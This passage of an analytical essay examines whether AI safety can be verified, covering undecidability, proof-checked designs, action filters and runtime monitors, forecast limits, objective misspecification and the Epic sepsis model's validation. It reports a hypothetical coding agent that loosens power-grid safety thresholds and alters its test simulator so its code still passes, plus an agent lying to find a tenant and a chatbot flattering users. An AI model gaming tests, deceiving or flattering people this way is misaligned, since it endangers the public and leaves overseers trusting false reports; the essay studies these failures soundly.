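Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who has argued alongside Tegmark for provably safe systems, responds to the undecidability argument that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their own software to be verifiable. The theorem does not contradict this answer, which is much the same as Yudkowsky's answer about chips.

Melo and colleagues describe how such a design might work. Engineers start with a finite set of parts proved to have the desired property, and combine them only by operations proved to preserve it. They can build an unlimited number of systems with the property this way. One such property is always halting. Each layer of a simple neural network halts because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other basic steps, so any finite stack of layers also halts.

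If the input has L bits, someone could then check all 2ᴸ inputs. But a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which makes about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, so a decidable problem can still be impossible to solve in practice. The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), is optimistic. Halting makes alignment decidable if someone has already written a function that judges the outputs, but, as Melo and colleagues themselves say, it does not make a system aligned.

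Loops can break the guarantee. A chatbot generates text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so developers limit the number of steps. An agent runs the chatbot inside another loop, and checking each output separately does not cover what the outputs do together. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set time. They accept that this reduces what a system can do, but the loss may be small. A delivery robot, for example, might have to return to the depot every evening.

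*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* accepts that checking one fixed, finite system is decidable, though it may be as hard in practice as solving chess by examining every position. But a system that rewrites itself may become any of infinitely many finite systems, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary property holds for all of them. The paper uses Rice's theorem again to prove that no algorithm can always predict whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

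The theorem doesn't support that "only". Suppose the kerb robot rewrites its route planner every night but can't alter the last few lines of code, which replace *go* with *wait* unless the latest percept was *clear*. Its behaviour keeps changing, but one proof covers every version. The paper treats such methods as sacrifices of generality because the robot can't make every possible change to itself. How much ability a system would lose by accepting only changes that come with a proof is an open question that undecidability alone doesn't settle.

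Jilk objected to proofs mainly because they took so much labour, and he expected this to continue without a breakthrough in theorem proving. AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks, so this objection is weaker than it was in 2016. Omohundro's proposal depends on this kind of help. An untrusted AI system would supply a design and a proof that the design meets a specification, and a small trusted program would check the proof. Checking each step is routine, even though finding the proof may be very hard.

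Someone still has to state what the proof should show. A critic of Omohundro's proposal pointed out that a programmer can prove that software never runs two motors against each other. Proving that a series of ordinary-looking requests won't trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database is harder, because the proof would need a description of every system the requests might reach. That description is Jackson and Zave's W.

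### The action filter

Jilk would place a filter, which he calls a "deontological governor", just before the motors. It receives the percepts and actions so far and the agent's proposed next action. If adding this action keeps the history in G, the filter passes the action to the motors. If not, the filter substitutes an action that does keep the history in G, which it can find by trying each possible action.

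The filter works whatever the agent's program is, so nobody has to analyse it. If the filter is correct and is the only route to the motors, the combined system has V, even when the agent learns or was designed to cause trouble. The filter needs the same corrections as the theorem. Under the rule that each action must match the next percept, it would have no safe action to substitute. G must also be decidable, and the filter needs a default action and a deadline in case the agent never proposes anything.

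Filters can't enforce every kind of rule. According to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), a monitor that can only stop a system can enforce only safety properties, which forbid something from ever happening. It can't make a robot deliver a parcel, and the robot can obey the kerb rule by waiting at the kerb forever.

Stopping is not always possible either. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) describes filters for systems that must respond at every step. Such a filter cannot halt or delay the system, so it instantly edits only the inputs and outputs that are unacceptable. It cannot take back anything it has already released. Its designers need to know that an acceptable output will always be available. For the delivery robot, waiting is a good default on the pavement but a bad one halfway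 across the road, so choosing a default requires knowledge of traffic.

When the actions are messages, even deciding whether one is acceptable can be hard. Großmann reports a 2026 proof that, in some settings, filtering a language model's output is computationally intractable. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes safety bounds that physical mechanisms enforce independently of the software. For example, a mechanical limit on the robot's speed would hold even if every program on board were faulty, but it would not stop a harmful message.

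Jilk's filter also cannot protect the child in a dark coat. If the camera reports *clear*, going keeps the history in G, so the filter lets the robot drive into the child. The collision would not invalidate a proof that the filter enforces G.

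## Can consequences be predicted well enough?

Whether a rule such as the kerb rule prevents injuries depends on what happens after the robot goes or waits. Jilk doubts that anyone can predict this well enough for a general agent, because chaos limits the prediction of physical systems and models of people are far worse than models of physics. Both points are correct, but a system's designers may not need to predict very far ahead.

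### How errors grow

In a chaotic system such as the weather, two almost identical starting states soon lead to quite different results. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this sensitivity in 1963. No forecaster can measure the starting state perfectly, so every forecast begins with a small error, δ₀. After a time t the error has grown to about δ₀e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate, known as the Lyapunov exponent. If Δ is the largest error that users can tolerate, the forecast stays useful for

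t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds ln(1,000)/0.35 to t, or about 20 days. To gain 20 days more, forecasters would need measurements a million times better than the original ones.

Better measurement therefore brings poor returns, but in this formula it always brings some. The real atmosphere may be less generous. Clouds change within minutes or hours, while weather systems thousands of kilometres across last for days, so small errors grow faster than large ones. Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, suppose that an error of size E grows at the rate aE^(−β), where a and β are positive constants. The forecast then lasts for

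t = (Δ^β − δ₀^β) / (aβ)

which can never exceed Δ^β/(aβ), even with perfect measurement. They estimated a as 0.1 per day and β as 0.63 from published experiments with an American weather model, on a scale where an error of 1 means that the forecast has lost all its information. On these figures, a starting error of 0.1 gives about 12.2 days before everything is lost. Reducing the error to 0.01 gives 15 days, reducing it to 0.001 gives 15.7, and removing it altogether gives 15.9. The estimate is rough, since Brisch and Kantz read their data off another team's graph of winds in one model.

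### How far ahead weather forecasts work

The two-week limit is older than that estimate. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere and extrapolated from that rate.

It still fairly describes the forecasts people can actually get. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from a machine-learned model. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the model's medium-range errors are typically 5–15% lower than those of the centre's physics-based model, and that rain forecasts gained half a day to a day of lead time. Weeks three and four remain "a very challenging forecasting timescale", according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation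 met with positive feedback*.

At that range, forecasters give probabilities for the average weather of a whole week. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to correct other models' past errors. The system came first for every variable in the opening season of ECMWF's real-time contest in 2025, against 34 other teams. Its score for rain was only 0.06 to 0.07, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the historical average for the time of year. The models of all six official forecasting centres scored below zero for rain.

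Vonich and Hakim challenge the idea that nature limits weather forecasts to two weeks. They ran GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state to bring the forecast as close as possible to the actual weather over the next 14 days. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. When they adjusted 61 of the starting states to fit 32 days of weather, the forecasts kept practical skill for 27.5 days and detectable skill for 33.

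Nobody can issue such a forecast, because finding the right starting state requires knowing the weather that followed. Scoring forecasts on the same weeks used to tune them also overstates their accuracy, although those tuned on 14 days kept some advantage until about day 30. The same starting states cut error at four days by 62% for GraphCast but only 21% for a different model, Pangu-Weather, so part of the tuning must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

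Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, the explosive early growth of the smallest errors, which they trace to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, errors grew more like those in physics-based models, but the forecasts were skilful for only two days. In response to this kind of worry, Vonich and Hakim say that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the model. They suspect that small-scale errors affect large-scale weather only weakly. Two weeks is still about right as a practical limit on weather forecasts, but we can no longer safely assume that it is a law of nature.

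This research also counts against Jilk's premise that validation needs complete models of the world. In a simplified atmosphere, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one network on every variable at every time step, and another on only the large, slow variables at longer intervals. The network with the complete data behaved more like the true system, but its forecasts of the large-scale pattern were about seven times worse. A model that leaves out the right details can therefore predict better than one that includes them. However, Hassanzadeh and colleagues also ask whether missing detail is part of the reason AI weather models do poorly on extremes with no precedent in their training data, which are the kind of events safety engineers care about.

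### Predicting what happens to people

The best-known test of social prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. For half the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit, the household's material hardship and any eviction, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the other half, and 160 teams submitted valid entries.

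The organisers scored each entry by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well and beat many of the teams. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. For evictions and layoffs, the errors were large for the families where the event happened and small for the rest. A model can achieve a low average error by treating every family as unlikely to lose its home, but this is no help to someone trying to foresee evictions.

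Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the models failed. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divides the expected squared error into two parts. Learning error is the distance between a prediction and the true average for everyone with the same data, and better methods can reduce it. Irreducible error is the variation among people whose data are identical, which no method can reduce without new data. One girl's grades fell after her father died. A boy the researchers call Charles got an average of 1.75 when the best model had predicted 3.15, because that term he attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. The last survey the models could use was taken when the children were nine, so it could not have recorded either event.

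Later work tested more outcomes, with similar results. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones, this elaborate procedure typically gained little over a very simple one. They used standard methods, so they did not test the strongest AI.

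For *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) had 147 researchers predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The team scored entries by F1, which combines the share of new parents that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, and is 1 for a perfect model. With official records on the whole population, the best entry scored 0.59 and a fine-tuned language model scored 0.57. With a survey of only 1,382 people, the best entry scored 0.76, but a model that used only their answers about whether and when they intended to have children scored 0.64.

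Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best possible score on the survey by simulating a population in which age, partnership, intentions and chance determined who had a child. Chance governed conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. They put the best possible score between about 0.86 and 0.94. Chance alone therefore rules out certainty about individuals, though better data and methods might still bring predictions closer to this limit.

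Some results are more hopeful. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models given essays by Britons born in 1958 predicted the writers' cognition and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessment did, or better.

AI systems have also become good at forecasting public events. Tournaments usually score forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena (2026)* reports that in 2024 the best language models scored 0.136, the general public about 0.121, and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding forecasting record) 0.096. Those models are long out of date. *Programming Prescience (2026)* cites evidence that pooled forecasts from language models can at least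 rival those of human crowds.

Questions in these tournaments name an event and a date, but open-ended consequences don't come with questions already written. A good forecaster could estimate the chance that the flat-letting agent's new tenant will fall behind on rent, but only if someone thought to ask. An AI system could help by suggesting thousands more questions, though nobody could tell when the list was complete.

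### An agent smarter than its makers

The system itself may be hard to predict too. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of an agent smarter than any human, even if they know its goals. His proof is that if a person could accurately predict such an agent's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is smarter.

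The proof covers less than its wording suggests. People can predict some decisions of a far better player, such as a chess grandmaster's move when only one is legal. Predicting a decision also doesn't always require the ability to make it, since someone could run a copy of the agent on the same inputs and see what it decides. But Yampolskiy's conclusion is plausible for ordinary purposes, where people must judge an agent before they have seen what it will do. He accepts that they can still make statistical predictions that are better than chance.

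Predicting an agent's moves is different from predicting the result. Yampolskiy points out that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves but could predict that it would try to win. He quotes other writers on "Vingean uncertainty" (named after the novelist Vernor Vinge), the idea that as an agent becomes more intelligent, observers grow less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their outcome.

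Greater ability makes it easier to predict that an AI system will achieve its stated goal, but not what side effects it will cause. This is enough to validate outcomes in chess, where winning is the only one anyone cares about. But an agent told to let a flat will predictably find a tenant if it is capable enough, and it might do so by lying about the damp. Yampolskiy similarly writes that most paths to a desirable state of the world are themselves undesirable and unsafe. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe but that people can still make it safer.

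### Correcting errors instead of predicting them

Many safe systems do not predict far ahead. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting who will open a window. It measures the temperature, compares it with the target and switches the heating on or off, which engineers call feedback control. Charles's mother did something similar. The best model in the Challenge had failed to predict his bad term, but she only had to notice it and tell him "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered.

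The formula for forecasts also shows how quick the feedback has to be. Suppose that a controller measures the state of a system with error δ₀ and corrects whatever deviation it finds, once every interval T. Between corrections the error grows to δ₀e^(λT), so it stays below the tolerable limit Δ as long as

T < (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The right-hand side equals the forecast horizon. The designers still need to predict, but only as far as the next correction. Suppose the delivery robot knows its position across the pavement to within 2 cm, can drift 32 cm before a wheel drops off the kerb, and any error would double every second. A 2 cm error would reach 32 cm after four doublings, so a correction must come within four seconds. Software that steers ten times a second is easily fast enough, but a remote operator who takes five seconds to react is too slow.

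This is a good answer to the argument from chaos. W here only has to cover the accuracy of the sensors, how fast errors grow and the power of the motors to correct them, not the complete physics of the street. For the few seconds in between, designers can use a deliberately pessimistic model, such as one in which a pedestrian may step in any direction. W can still be false, as it was at Warsaw.

Averages provide another way round the difficulty. Sivak's contestants could not say reliably who would have a child, but the share of people who do so can be much steadier. If N people each have probability p of some outcome, and the outcomes of any two people have correlation ρ, the variance of the share is

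p(1 − p) × [1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N)]

If p is 15%, the proportion in the Dutch records, the share among 100 independent people typically varies by about 3.6 percentage points. Among a million, it varies by less than 0.04 percentage points. A bound on how often a robot hurts someone is a claim about an average, so people can support it without predicting any particular accident.

But if ρ is even 0.01, the share among a million people varies by 3.6 points again, as if there were only 100 of them. Tenants may be close to independent if they each make their own mistakes, but a million tenants who take advice from the same AI model are not, because one flaw in the model can mislead them all in the same week.

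Feedback fails when it arrives more slowly than the harm spreads. A developer may learn only after months that a chatbot's flattery has fed users' delusions, and by then the chatbot has flattered many more people. Feedback also fails when the first error is irreversible, such as a cyclist's death rather than a crushed parcel that the company can replace.

It can also fail when the surroundings adapt to the system. Drivers who learn that delivery robots always stop may no longer give way to them, and then the first month's accident rate is a poor guide to the second's. Fast feedback doesn't solve this, and sometimes makes it worse. Suppose the letting agent and a rival landlord's agent take turns, once a minute, to set their rent 1% below the other's. Each is correcting an error, as its owner intended, and after 69 minutes the rent has halved. A minimum rent would have prevented this, but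 one of the landlords would have had to foresee the need for it.

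## Can acceptable outcomes be written down?

The two landlords needed only a minimum rent, which is easy to state. Jilk's order "never kill a human" sounds just as easy. Jilk simplifies it further by assuming that the system can always tell humans from everything else, which leaves only "kill" to define.

### Lists and causes

One way to define killing is to list methods and instruments, such as weapons and poisons. Jilk thinks no such list can be complete, and that an agent that gains reward from killing someone will find a method that isn't on it. For a machine with few abilities, the list may still be good enough. A delivery robot might hit people, trip them or block their way, and after some years of accident reports its makers would probably know most of the ways it can kill. A list for the letting agent is harder to write, because it could cause a death by putting a tenant in a flat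 with a faulty boiler or by giving her new address to a violent former husband. But Jilk's point about reward applies only to agents that gain something from a death. Other agents don't search for gaps in the list, so a gap matters only if they come across it by accident.

The other way is to forbid the result however it comes about, as in "do not be the cause of a human's death". This needs no list, but Jilk objects that it only moves the problem to defining "cause". One natural definition, that an action caused a death if the person would otherwise have lived, is both too broad and too narrow. If a robot holds up a pedestrian for ten seconds and a lorry hits her at the next junction, the robot caused her death by this definition. If two robots block a fire exit and either alone would have been enough, neither caused the deaths inside, because the people would have died anyway.

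Designers could instead limit risk, by forbidding any action that raises someone's chance of dying by more than one in a billion. This rule would allow the ten-second delay in the lorry example, which was as likely to save the pedestrian as to kill her. But the designers would need a model of streets and people to estimate the risk of each action, and they would have to choose a baseline to compare it with. They would also have to defend the limit, because a fleet that makes a billion deliveries a year, each raising one person's risk by the full amount allowed, will kill about one person a year without breaking the rule.

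### Consequences without an end

Planners faced this difficulty long before AI developers did. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) contrasted problems in chess or mathematics with social problems such as poverty, which they called "wicked". A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because describing it already means choosing a kind of solution. Someone who describes poverty as a lack of skills will propose training, and someone who describes it as a lack of jobs will propose investment. A wicked problem also has no ultimate test of a solution. A new motorway changes where people live and work, and those changes lead to others, so planners can never say that all the results are in. Later effects may outweigh the benefits they first counted.

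Rittel and Webber also argue that a pluralistic society has no indisputable public good. Jilk set this problem aside, so in their view the task is even harder than he described. But they accept that talking about "optimal solutions" to social problems can make sense with "severe qualifications". For example, a city could judge the motorway only by road deaths within five years. It could then check whether the motorway met that standard, although residents could still argue that the standard was wrong.

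The philosopher James Lenman took the point about time further in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), an attack on the view that the results of an act determine whether it is right. In his example, a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman around 100 BC, and she was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Many ordinary acts may have effects on this scale, because small changes in who meets whom, and when, alter which people are born. Lenman concluded that we don't know most of the results of anything we do, so we can't use results to decide how to act.

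If an acceptable outcome has to be good over the whole of history, nobody can ever test whether a delivery was acceptable. *Clues for Consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that we can still have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better results. For example, suppose one way of acting beats another by 1 unit in its foreseeable effects, and unforeseeable effects add a normally distributed random amount to the difference, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100. On a single occasion, the better way has only a 50.4% chance of turning out better. Over 10,000 independent occasions, the foreseeable advantage adds up to 10,000 units and the standard deviation of the random part also grows to 10,000, so the chance rises to 84%. Over 90,000 occasions, it is 99.9%.

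*Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) accepts that nobody can independently defend the assumption that unforeseeable effects cancel out, but argues that all practical reasoning depends on it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves applied the principle of indifference only to "simple" cases, where we have no particular reason to expect the unforeseen effects to favour either act. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails. Either way, the assumption fits a robot that happens to delay a pedestrian better than a chatbot that flatters its users, because flattery pushes in the same direction in every conversation.

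### Optimising an incomplete objective

A gap in a written requirement becomes more dangerous when the system optimises, because the system may score higher by making whatever was left out worse. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used a simple model to work out when this happens. The world has L attributes, and people always prefer more of each. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises with every attribute, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. The agent's objective includes fewer than L attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to raise its score for as long as it can.

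Their example is a website that ranks content. The attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose that the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, that none can fall below zero, and that the system changes them in equal pairs:

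| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system helps people at first because revenue and engagement started so low. After the second row, the objective keeps rising while utility falls. Anyone who tested the system only up to that row would have had strong evidence that the objective worked.

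Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the agent's objective ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute such as well-being were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue. That would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

The loss can be small, as in the table, where utility ends less than 2 below where it started. A further theorem gives conditions for much larger losses. Suppose that for every level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means roughly that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or takes utility below u. If some omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any incomplete objective eventually takes utility down to u or lower, however low u is. For example, let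 revenue A and well-being D satisfy e^A + e^D ≤ 100, with utility A + D. Lowering D from 0 to −10 raises the highest possible A from 4.595 to 4.605. An agent that maximises revenue alone will give up 10 units of well-being for that 0.01, and will then keep lowering well-being for even smaller gains.

The theorems hold for any algorithm the agent uses, but they assume that the objective is fixed, that the agent pursues it to the limit, and that every attribute left out of the objective competes for resources with the attributes in it. The last assumption is often false. For example, a delivery robot can save time by putting pedestrians at risk, but making them lonely would not help it deliver faster.

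Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid the loss. If the agent keeps every omitted attribute constant, any gain in its objective is a real gain. In the example, though, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 available, so the agent could do nothing useful. Changing the objective along the way solves this. The designers first tell the system to maximise revenue plus diversity while holding the other two constant, which moves the pair from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5. They then do the same with engagement and well-being, and utility reaches its maximum of 20. The designers must know the current value of all four attributes to do this, and in practice they may have only a proxy for well-being. If the agent can't hold the rest constant, it must avoid waste and change the world slowly enough for people to react.

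### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of a highly capable coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. It is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The looser thresholds reduce outages but create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would have done little damage, because its changes would have been rejected. Marklund and colleagues stress that designers can patch any failure they have identified, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

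They also prove a lower bound on the information that a safe objective must contain:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V, q)

r\* represents the designers' true preferences over outcomes, and r̂ is the objective they write. The left side is the number of bits that r̂ carries about r\*. V is the lowest acceptable average value, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and q is slightly more than the average value that results when an agent maximises an objective unrelated to what people want. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. For each outcome, we can calculate the probability that a capable agent would bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities. If V is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, a safe objective must carry at least 4 billion bits about r\*.

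That is only about 500 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount would be prohibitive. They reason that describing one outcome, such as a complete future record of the agent's prompts and logs, might take terabytes, and that designers would need to describe millions or billions of outcomes in case the agent can't reach the first few. But D depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which may be far fewer than it takes to describe one in full. For D to reach one terabyte, q would have to be about one divided by a number with trillions of digits.

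The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives the agent no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value. They argue that the bound stays just as large if the outcomes in each group are equally attainable. That seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent could keep the lights on for a year in almost any environment, even though it could rarely produce one exact record of that year.

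They also prove that an agent under the right limit on optimisation can do better than an uninformed one, even if its objective contains very little information, but the proof doesn't show where that limit lies. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. Whether further optimisation helps depends on the error, which is the objective's score minus the true value. If extreme errors are rarer than extremely good outcomes, the highest scores mostly reflect good outcomes, and further optimisation helps. If extreme errors are more common, the highest scores mostly reflect errors, and further optimisation can do harm. Finding out which case applies would require knowing how the errors are distributed, but nobody can write down the true goal against which they are measured. People can judge a sample of outcomes without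 a written rule, although a sample will contain few extreme cases. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI. This is less certain than their point about the breaking point, because not knowing how the errors are distributed also makes it hard to rule out the harmless case.

Young, who proposed physical limits on robots, also argues that any specification of a concept such as harm must be incomplete. Let O be whether something really is harmful and I be what the specification implies about it. Then

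I(O; I) < H(O)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about O and I(O; I) is the part that the specification removes. Information theory by itself allows the two sides to be equal. Young gets the strict inequality by assuming that harm is an ambiguous concept external to the specification, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

Even if it is true, an incomplete specification can be safe. Suppose that 10% of a robot's possible actions are harmful, and the specification forbids 20% of all possible actions, including every harmful one. Then H(O), the uncertainty about whether an action is harmful, is 0.47 bits, and I(O; I), the information the specification gives about this, is 0.27 bits. The specification captures only 57% of the information, but a robot that obeys it never takes a harmful action.

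### Narrower requirements

Designers can therefore specify forbidden states without defining everything good. For example, they can require that a robot never exceed walking pace within a metre of a person. As with the 30-ton bridge, a cautious rule can rely on a crude world model. But this approach omits every harm that nobody thought to forbid. Optimisation can make those harms more likely, since closing one harmful route to a high score leaves the others open. If the power company forbids its agent to change the safety thresholds, the agent can still alter the simulator.

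A requirement can also specify a time horizon and an affected population. For example, it could cover injuries to pedestrians within ten metres of the robot, in the 24 hours after it passes. Clinical researchers do much the same when they state in advance whom they will follow, for how long, and which results will count. Rittel and Webber said this kind of qualification had to come first, and it makes R testable. But the requirement in this example leaves out the courier who loses his job, and any injury that appears on the second day. If the developers also train the system on this measure, whatever lies outside it becomes an omitted attribute. For example, a letting agent that maximises profit over 12 months can score higher by delaying repairs until the thirteenth month.

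Another option is to compare the world with what it would have been without the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to penalise an AI system for making the likely states of the world differ from those expected if it had never existed. This penalty doesn't require a list of harms, but it discourages large benefits too, and someone has to exempt the changes people asked for, such as a tenant moving in. The comparison depends on a model, because nobody can observe the world without the system. Doing nothing can also be harmful, such as when a robot stops halfway across a road.

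*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) argues that measures of impact have worked only in fairly simple settings, such as grid worlds, because they require someone to observe the state of the environment. Osogami is concerned with human extinction, and he thinks the relevant states of the world are too hard to define or observe. He proposes regulating sequences of actions instead, because an agent's designers choose its possible actions and the agent can record which ones it takes. In the simplest version, regulators allow an agent to take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. After T actions, the agent must stop or consult a human. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

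This avoids having to write down acceptable outcomes, but only by assuming that each action is harmless in normal conditions. For the robot at the kerb, a single *go* is harmless or deadly depending on whether someone is in the road. Osogami wants a sequence to be acceptable from any normal starting state, which would forbid *go* altogether. He suggests that the starting state may matter less over a long sequence, but concedes that the mathematical condition for this rarely holds in the real world. Regulators would also have little evidence for allowing an eleventh action, because 100 permitted actions make 10²⁰ sequences of ten, and they could see only a tiny fraction of them.

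Osogami presents the proposal as a baseline and lists several gaps. It isn't clear which actions should count towards the limit, since one call to an outside program may do more than a thousand words of text. It also isn't clear how to make sure an agent stops at the limit. Agents that work together on purpose could report their actions to one another and share a limit, but he has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance, like those of the two landlords' agents.

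## Can outcomes be observed and traced to the system?

A requirement such as "no pedestrian injuries within ten metres of the robot in the 24 hours after it passes" is only useful if someone can find out who was injured and whether the robot was responsible. Medicine has the most experience with this problem, since doctors have long needed to know whether patients recovered because of a treatment or would have recovered anyway. Researchers now use medical research methods to assess AI systems.

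Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heartbeat had a whoosh in it. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said, crediting an AI tool that checks her work. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Njeri may well be right about the tool, but the counterfactual (what would have happened without it) can't be observed for any single patient.

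With many patients, researchers can get around this by randomly assigning who gets the system. If the groups are large, they start out alike in nearly every respect, including ones nobody thought to measure, so a later difference too big to be luck probably came from the system. The researchers don't need to know how the software or the human body works. In Jackson and Zave's terms, they observe R directly instead of deriving it from W and S. This is a good answer to Jilk's premise that validation requires complete models of the world, at least for countable outcomes.

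### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals often install prediction software without any such comparison. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical-records software, released a model that regularly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the risk is high. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

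In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. In medicine, "external validation" means checking a model's predictions on patients from outside the group used to develop it, which is narrower than checking how using the model affects patients. The model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of stays. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

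Much of the gap came from the choice of proxy measure. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on this measure by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. His team used clinical criteria instead and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

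A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital tested this explanation. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole stay, 0.62 using only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

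### Predictions that change what they predict

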